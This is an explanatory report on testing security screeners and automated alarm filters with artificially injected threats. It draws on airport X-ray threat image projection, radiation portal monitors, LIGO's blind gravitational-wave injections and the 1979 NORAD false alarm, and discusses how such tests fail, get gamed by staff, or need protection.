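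The diffusion model often failed to fill the space it was told to draw in, so Sun and colleagues needed a second program to find where the item had ended up. This smaller finding may matter more to a site that wants to generate artificial intruders. If the site logged only what the software was told to draw, half a person that the filter missed would be recorded as a whole person missed. Someone therefore has to check generated events before they are counted.

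### When the X-ray machine also looks for bombs

Some cabin baggage X-ray machines now detect explosives automatically and alert the screener to suspicious bags. The meaning of a TIP score on these machines depends on whether the software inserts the artificial bomb before or after the detection algorithm runs.

If an algorithm marks 90 of every 100 real bombs, and a screener reports 95 percent of the marked bombs and 60 percent of the unmarked ones, together they catch 85.5 + 6 = 91.5 of every 100.

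| Where the artificial bomb enters | What the screener sees | TIP score |
|---|---|---|
| After the algorithm, without a mark | A bomb that the algorithm seems to have missed | 60% |
| After the algorithm, always with a mark | A bomb that the algorithm seems to have found | 95% |
| Before the algorithm | A mark on most bombs, as with real ones | 91.5%, if the algorithm treats artificial bombs like real ones |

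These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. The 60 percent measures how well the screener works as a backup to the algorithm, and would make a competent screener look poor if the airport compared it with scores from older machines. The 95 percent measures only how often the screener agrees with a correct alert. The 91.5 percent measures the screener and algorithm together, but it requires an artificial bomb that includes the measurements the algorithm uses to recognise explosive material. A picture of a bomb might convince the screener without triggering the algorithm. An airport should therefore ask the manufacturer where insertion happens, and record whether each test image had a mark.

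Testing screeners as a backup to the machine is worthwhile because they may rely on it. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 certified screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives. Half of each group had an automatic aid. The aid improved the students' accuracy but not the screeners', although the screeners followed its advice more often than the students did, both when it reported a threat and when it reported none.

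The aid in that experiment was correct 75 percent of the time. Its errors were false alarms and marks on the wrong object, so its all-clears were always right. The study therefore doesn't show how many threats screeners miss when the aid fails to mark them. Checkpoints could measure this by showing screeners unmarked artificial threats. In an alarm station where the filter displays its best guess, the equivalent test would use an artificial intruder that the filter has labelled as an animal.

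### Simulated sources in real cargo measurements

Ports and border crossings use radiation portal monitors, which measure gamma rays from each truck that drives between them. Bananas, cat litter and medical supplies give off radiation, so most alarms have harmless causes. The authorities therefore have the same reason as a nuclear site to want a filter.

Injection is simpler for radiation portal monitors than for X-ray or video because gamma rays from a source and from everything else add up in the detector. If a truck would produce 1,000 counts and a hidden source 50, the monitor registers about 1,050, and no one has to calculate a shadow or covered background. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used this approach in *The use of artificial neural networks in PVT-based radiation portal monitors* (PVT is the plastic in the detectors). They took data from working monitors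 and in some cases added a simulated spectrum, the count of gamma rays at each energy, to the measured one. They concluded that neural networks could reduce nuisance alarms.

Even this simple kind of merging can make artificial events detectably different from real ones. Radioactive decay is random, so a source that averages 50 counts will usually give between 43 and 57. A simulated source that added exactly 50 every time would be unnaturally regular, and an algorithm trained on it could learn that regularity.

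Engineers can run the algorithm on real measurements of many ordinary trucks, choose an alarm threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms, and then add simulated sources to the measurements to see how many the algorithm detects at that threshold. An alarm station could do the same with its own recorded nuisance alarms, so only the intruders would need to be artificial.

Ordinary traffic alone isn't enough to test whether an algorithm misses threats. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation project, ERNIE, applies machine learning to portal monitors. *User Interface Design and Development* (Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues, 2013) says ERNIE is meant to support officers' decisions, because most alarms are false and each one sends a team to check the cargo. According to *Optimizing the Performance of Radionuclide Identification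 Software* (Fotion, 2016), ERNIE was still silently collecting data at the port of Tacoma. The aim was to reduce false alarms without missing more threats, but a silent ERNIE could measure only the change in false alarms and hardly any change in missed threats.

Fotion's own project, on related software that identifies radioactive substances, shows how to make artificial events suitably difficult. She wanted test spectra that the software would identify about three times out of four, because very easy ones are uninformative. Her first measure of difficulty, which compared signal with background over the whole spectrum, hardly predicted whether the software would succeed. The measure worked once she limited it to the peaks, which distinguish one substance from another. She then generated about 100 random spectra for each of 82 substances.

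For intrusion video, the equivalent mistake would be to grade artificial intruders by, for example, the brightness of the whole picture when the filter depends on how clearly the figure stands out from the background. Fotion's scoring weighted each substance by how often it turns up, so failure on an extremely rare one hardly affected the score. That would need changing for a nuclear site, where intruders are the rare case.

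### The secret signal in the gravitational wave detectors

LIGO has two observatories in the United States that use lasers to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly, so LIGO and its European partner Virgo used artificial events to prepare their software and people to recognise one in noisy data.

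Experimenters injected signals by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) explains that this tests the whole chain, from the instrument through data recording to the analysis software. The experimenters made thousands of these injections on schedule and marked them second by second in the data, according to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014). They also made a few blind injections. The analysts knew only that there might be some, so they could not safely dismiss a signal as a test.

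An early blind injection arrived while the ground was shaking at one observatory, and a data quality rule had removed that period from the final list of candidates. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the organisers revealed the answers before the team had searched the removed periods for strong signals. The signal stood out clearly in the removed data, but the team had lost the chance to learn how it would have handled such a discovery. A site that tests its alarm filter with blind injections should reveal nothing until reviewers have finished checking the alarms the filter hid.

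The famous injection took place on 16 September 2010. According to LIGO, the strong signal was noticed within about a minute of reaching the detectors, and staff alerted partner telescopes, which searched the sky for an afterglow. The analysts estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They learned that the signal was artificial only when they opened an envelope on 14 March 2011.

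The test worked, but the analysts' conclusions did not fully match the injected signal. They had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, whereas the signal represented a neutron star and a black hole merging elsewhere in the sky. The injection software caused the mismatch. It used an outdated model of the signal and had a plus or minus sign reversed for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right answer. A site that injects an intruder into several sensors could make similar errors. The filter might still recognise an intrusion but place it on the wrong path, so engineers should check the injection before concluding that the filter is at fault.

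A second search, which looked for bursts of any shape instead of comparing the data with calculated signals, did not report the same event as a detection. It estimated that noise would produce something similar about once in three years, which was too often for its threshold of once in eight years. One algorithm can therefore convincingly detect an artificial event that another does not, so a site that replaces its filter has to repeat the tests.

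### A test that nobody had written down

In the most recent study, *GW070605*, published in February 2026, Fong, Cannon and colleagues reanalysed the old data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong less than once in a billion years. Neither the public lists nor LIGO's internal records listed an injection at that time.

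The researchers became suspicious because a burst of interference coincided almost exactly with the end of the signal. They checked the channels that record the commands sent to the mirrors and found the signal in the one used for blind injections. Someone had apparently made a flawed test and never listed it. The earlier software couldn't have found the signal because it required at least two detectors, and only one was running.

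The practical lesson for a site is to keep an automatic record of what the injection equipment does, separate from the log staff fill in. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, the public list for the later run, also notes discrepancies between its own records, so even careful scientists evidently can't rely on a single log. Fong and colleagues also draw a lesson about reviewing software. Their plots of the data showed the interference but not the signal, so anyone who judged by appearance would have rejected a correct detection. Supervisors reviewing a video filter's decisions could likewise reject a correct detection of a faint figure.

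The paper also shows why the alarm threshold matters when comparing two algorithms. Fong and colleagues added simulated mergers to the recorded data and counted how many the modern software recovered. At the lenient threshold where signals become indistinguishable from noise, the modern software was about as sensitive as the old. At a strict threshold of one false alarm in 7,000 years, it would detect about 55 times as many mergers. That figure is rough because the old software's sensitivity at the strict threshold is known from a single event, the 2010 injection. A site should still compare filters at the threshold it intends to use, because filters that perform equally at one threshold may differ greatly at another.

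### Comparing real and artificial intruders at the same fence

Replayed recordings of testers avoid most of the merging problem because the person was really in the scene, although storing and replaying the video may leave other traces. The recordings also lack variety if the same few people appear in all of them. Figures drawn into live video can have both problems. Sensor signals fall between these two cases. Vibrations from a person and from the wind add up at least roughly, as gamma rays do, so engineers could add a recording of a person's vibrations to a recording of wind and test the result against a real person on a windy day.

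A site can check for traces left by the insertion software by using the same software to insert harmless things, such as foxes. If the filter reports an intruder more often for inserted foxes than for real ones, it is probably reacting to the insertion.

To measure how much testing with artificial intruders overstates performance, the site could pair each one with a real one. A tester walks a route, and the software draws the same person on the same route into video of the empty zone recorded minutes earlier. These results for 300 such pairs are invented.

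| | Filter passes the artificial version | Filter hides the artificial version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter passes the real walk | 280 | 4 |
| Filter hides the real walk | 13 | 3 |

The filter misses 16 real walks (5.3 percent) but only 7 artificial ones (2.3 percent). Only the 17 pairs with different outcomes show whether the artificial versions are easier to detect. The filter misses the real walk in 13 of these pairs and the artificial one in 4. If the two versions were equally easy to detect, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. The site would have fairly good evidence that its artificial intruders are too easy, and should assume that the filter misses real intruders about twice as often as artificial ones, though this ratio is uncertain because there are so few misses.

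Pairs can't help with intruders unlike any of the testers. Engineers can get some idea of the risk by leaving one kind of movement, such as crawling, out of the training data and then testing the filter on it. If detection falls as sharply as it did for the unfamiliar knives, they should expect a similar fall for any way of approaching that nobody thought to record.

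## What can go wrong when artificial events enter a live security system?

A realistic artificial intruder makes a good test, but it becomes dangerous if nobody tells the staff in time that it isn't real. Staff can also dismiss a real threat as a test. Tests can get in the way of real alarms, and people may start working to improve their scores rather than security. The injection equipment needs protection because anyone who controls it could create alarms or pass off real ones as tests.

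### A test that looked like a missile attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, showed a simulated mass attack as if it were real. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was testing new warning software by simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that the staff couldn't immediately recognise the attack as spurious and properly began the procedures for a real one (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, declassified White House file, 1979). NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

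Officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute and concluded in less than six that the attack was false. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, and the launch-detection satellites had detected none. Some of this information reached the command posts directly from the sensors, without passing through NORAD's display.

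An alarm station may not have that protection. The more realistic a site makes its artificial intrusions, with matching signals from several sensors and cameras, the fewer inconsistencies its operators can find. They also have less time to look. In the queueing model described earlier, the response force reaches an intruder in 70 seconds, so armed guards would arrive long before six minutes had passed. The site therefore needs a way to identify a test that doesn't depend on operators noticing inconsistencies.

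Early press reports blamed an employee who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation had inexplicably moved from the computers under test to the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of investigation that his staff couldn't reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Because the cause was uncertain, NORAD needed a remedy that would work in any of these cases. It banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. It then moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO).

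Other test data still travelled over the live lines. To check its connections, NORAD regularly sent the other command posts messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would be. On 3 June 1980 a faulty component replaced some of the zeros, and the messages reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, while NORAD was looking for the cause, the fault produced another false alert. NORAD then changed the line checks to an ordinary test format, so that a wrong digit could no longer turn a check into a warning. It also added software to compare each outgoing message with the original input, and a display showing what the other posts were receiving.

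On 19 April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test image, but the message revealing the test did not appear. TSA head Kip Hawley gave this explanation the next day, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. The screener alerted her supervisor at 1:15 p.m., and the checkpoints did not reopen until 3:40 p.m. (AP's *Security scare disrupts planes*). The closure affected at least 120 flights. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, says officials also evacuated the airport.

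Hawley said he was pleased with how the screeners had performed, and they did act correctly on what they knew. A hand search found nothing that matched the image, but a passenger might already have carried a real bomb away from the checkpoint. A supervisor with access to a separate record of every inserted image could have checked in seconds whether this one was artificial.

Rare failures add up when a site runs many tests. If 20 operators each face 125 artificial intrusions in half a year, the site injects 5,000 a year. If the reveal fails once in 1,000 times, armed guards will respond to an artificial intrusion about five times a year. To keep this below once in ten years, the reveal would have to fail less than once in 50,000 times, and showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 150,000 injections without a failure.

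A system can reveal that an event was artificial through both a message on the operator's console and a separate record that a supervisor can check. If each fails once in 1,000 injections and their failures are independent, both should fail together only about once in a million injections, or once in 200 years. But if both read the same list from the same computer, one fault can disable them together.

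If neither reveal gives an answer within a few seconds, the site should treat the alarm as real and send the guards. They will occasionally go out for nothing, and an armed response always carries some risk, but the opposite default would leave a real intruder unchallenged whenever the test system broke down.

### A real threat that looks like a test

People who see many tests have good reason to expect that the next threat will also be a test. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners would see about 1,000 artificial guns for every real one if firearms were as rare there as at US checkpoints.

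Buser and colleagues, citing earlier work by Schwaninger, warn that screeners who encounter threats only as test images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no test image is present. The message should instead make them more suspicious. Suppose that over ten years an alarm station operator correctly reports 2,250 artificial intruders, mistakes 50 harmless alarms for an intruder, and reports one real intruder. When the system indicates that a reported intruder was not artificial, the chance that it is real rises from 1 in 2,301 to 1 in 51.

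| | Chance that a reported intruder is real |
|---|---|
| Before the reveal | 1 in 2,301 (0.04%) |
| After a message that it was not a test | 1 in 51 (2%) |

The message rules out the most common explanation, so a real intruder becomes about 45 times as likely. But an operator who has received it 50 times, each time for a fox or a shadow, may well learn to relax when it appears.

Covert tests are the obvious remedy for the false reassurance a screener can get from the message that no test image is present. In a covert test at an airport, the screener gets this message, and a colleague then finds a real knife in the bag. Buser and colleagues argue that frequent covert tests raise screeners' expectation of threats, and that this is one reason TIP can't replace the tests. Buser and colleagues don't measure the false reassurance or the effect of covert tests on it.

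Covert tests would have to be fairly frequent to make much difference. A screener who worked at that airport for all four years would have seen about 2,760 artificial threats, while the screeners in the covert test analysis averaged between two and three covert tests each. The true number was somewhat higher because the analysis left out some kinds of covert test, and colleagues presumably talk about the tests they fail. An alarm station could also run covert tests by occasionally sending a live tester to the perimeter. The software would correctly show that the alarm wasn't an injection, and a patrol would find a person there.

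Staff should also treat every alarm as real until the system reveals otherwise. This rule is easier to follow if the steps are identical for tests and real alarms, because operators then gain nothing by guessing which it is. The console shouldn't have a button that only checks whether an alarm is a test. Operators should have to name the zone and describe what they see before the answer appears.

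Frequent false alerts can also make senior officials complacent. After the 1979 alert, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote that such alerts weren't rare and that officials' complacency in handling them disturbed him. Supervisors who check the record of injections dozens of times a month could become complacent too, so they should have to confirm that an alert matches the record, including its time and zone, before calling off a response.

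### A test and a real event at the same time

An operator dealing with an artificial intruder in one zone may be slower to notice a real one in another. This should happen rarely. If each of 125 tests takes three minutes, including the replay after a miss, they occupy just over six of the 1,080 hours in 90 twelve-hour shifts, so a real intrusion at a random moment would coincide with a test about 0.6 percent of the time. Even a small improvement in detection from the tests would probably outweigh that risk, but only if the delay is short and nothing hides the real alarm.

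The system should display every genuine alarm immediately, even during a test. It could also cancel the test and restore the live picture whenever a genuine alarm arrives. The site shouldn't score cancelled tests, so with 100 alarms a day it would lose nearly one three-minute test in five. With a filter that passes only five alarms a day, it would lose about one in 100.

A real event can also make a test more convincing. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued, according to the National Security Archive, that the November 1979 alert could have gone worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was plausible, since GAO lists two detections of real objects from the same period that resembled attacks. In October 1979 a falling rocket body looked like a missile launch on radar, and in March 1980 a Soviet training missile seemed to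 be heading for the United States. If either had happened during the November test, the sensors would have shown activity too.

At an alarm station, an artificial intruder might appear at the north fence while a deer sets off a sensor nearby, and the sensor's alarm would seem to confirm the intruder. Cancelling a test when a genuine alarm arrives would prevent this confusion, provided the operator learns immediately which of the two was artificial.

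### When staff work for the score

Staff who are penalized for low scores may find ways to raise them that don't improve security. The best description of this is in *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), a study of an Italian airport. Bassetti spent 13 months there from April 2013 and later interviewed 24 security guards and 14 police officers.

Guards studied the test images together, showing unfamiliar ones to nearby colleagues and discussing them. One guard who had just found a test image asked what the three balls in it were. A colleague recognised the picture, but the first guard could only guess that they were bombs, and neither seemed to care much. They had learned to recognise the image without learning what the threat was. Guards also tipped each other off when they spotted a test image on a colleague's screen, so some hits were credited to the wrong person.

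In the autumn of 2013, the company responsible for the X-ray equipment introduced a new image library, which included many everyday items, such as nail files and containers of liquid, as well as weapons. At the same time, the guards' employer, a private security company, began to penalise anyone who found less than 80 percent of the test images in a month. These guards received a warning letter and had to work unpaid extra hours, accept a wage cut, or both. The top three guards each got a fuel voucher for 50 euros.

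The guards responded by pressing the test button for nearly every container except trays with shoes or a laptop. This protected their scores but stopped the belt each time and lengthened the queues. A guard who presses for everything gets a perfect hit rate, so the score no longer measures anything. One guard explained the danger of looking out for trivial test items in every bag: "But then you forget the knife!" Others said pressing every time at least let them stop worrying about whether a bottle was real.

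After protests through union meetings and a complaint to the labour inspectorate, the company dropped the penalties and instead sent low scorers letters telling them to do two extra hours of simulator training. The guards kept pressing the button. Before the changes, colleagues and superiors had regarded frequent needless presses as a sign of insecurity, but now even the local manager approved of them.

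Bassetti studied one airport and didn't measure how many real threats the guards found, so the forgotten knife is a concern she didn't test. The new library and the penalties were introduced together, so her study also can't show how much each contributed to the habit. The habit outlasted the penalties, which suggests that it was at least partly due to the library or to the test guards had to pass every three years, in which their scores still counted.

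The guards had a good case against the monthly scores. The company calculated them without regard to each guard's time at the screen. If the guards saw test images as often as screeners at the European airport in the 2025 study, each would see about 58 a month. A guard who detected 85 percent of them in the long run would then score below 80 percent by chance in about 15 percent of months, or nearly twice a year.

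A site should therefore use scores for training at first, and consider consequences for individuals only once the scores are reliable and staff accept them. Starting with penalties and relaxing them later may not work, because staff may keep the habits they learned to protect themselves. The site should remove trivial items from the library and let people challenge a result. Some Italian guards photographed the screen with their phones as evidence for disputes. A nuclear site could hardly allow this, so the system should keep a recording that both sides can review.

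Alarm station operators have less reason to report everything, since a report normally brings out armed guards. But if a message reveals the test before a report has any consequences, operators can report any alarm just to find out whether it is a test. Requiring a description before the message appears makes this more work. As with airport scores, the site should also check each operator's false alarms.

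### Who controls the injections

A system that inserts test alarms needs access to the operators' screens, and if it also tells operators which alarms were tests, it can make an alarm go away. Removing a real alarm is more dangerous than adding a false one, which wastes a response. If sabotage, a mistake or a software fault marks a real alarm as a test, operators might not respond to it.

Separating the test system from the live one, as NORAD did, is safest, but injecting events during normal work requires a connection between the two. A site can still limit what that connection allows. The injection equipment should be able to add events but not delete or relabel genuine alarms. The console should accept an alarm as a test only if it matches an entry that the independent record received before the event, and should treat every other alarm as real.

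The number of people with access matters as much as the design. GAO's later testimony on the missile-warning system, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, attributes the false warnings to lax test procedures as well as a faulty chip. The EU limits who may manage TIP. A nuclear site could go further and require two people, neither of them an operator who takes the tests, to approve any change to the library, the schedule or the reveal. Nobody on shift should be able to see the schedule, but the supervisor can check an alarm against the record once an operator has reported it.

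Someone outside the alarm station should regularly match each alarm revealed as a test to an injection in the independent record. If the console revealed 2,501 tests but the record contains only 2,500 injections, a genuine alarm was marked as a test, and someone has to find out which. Equal totals don't rule out this error, because an injection that was never revealed as a test could offset it.

The simplest protection is to inject fewer artificial events. Most of the testing could move to a copy of the filter and a simulator, neither of which needs access to the live screens. If each operator then faced only ten live injections in half a year, the site would inject 400 a year instead of 5,000. With a reveal that fails once in 1,000 times, guards would respond to a nonexistent intruder about once every two and a half years, even without a second reveal. Operators would also have far less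 reason to assume that the next intruder is a test.
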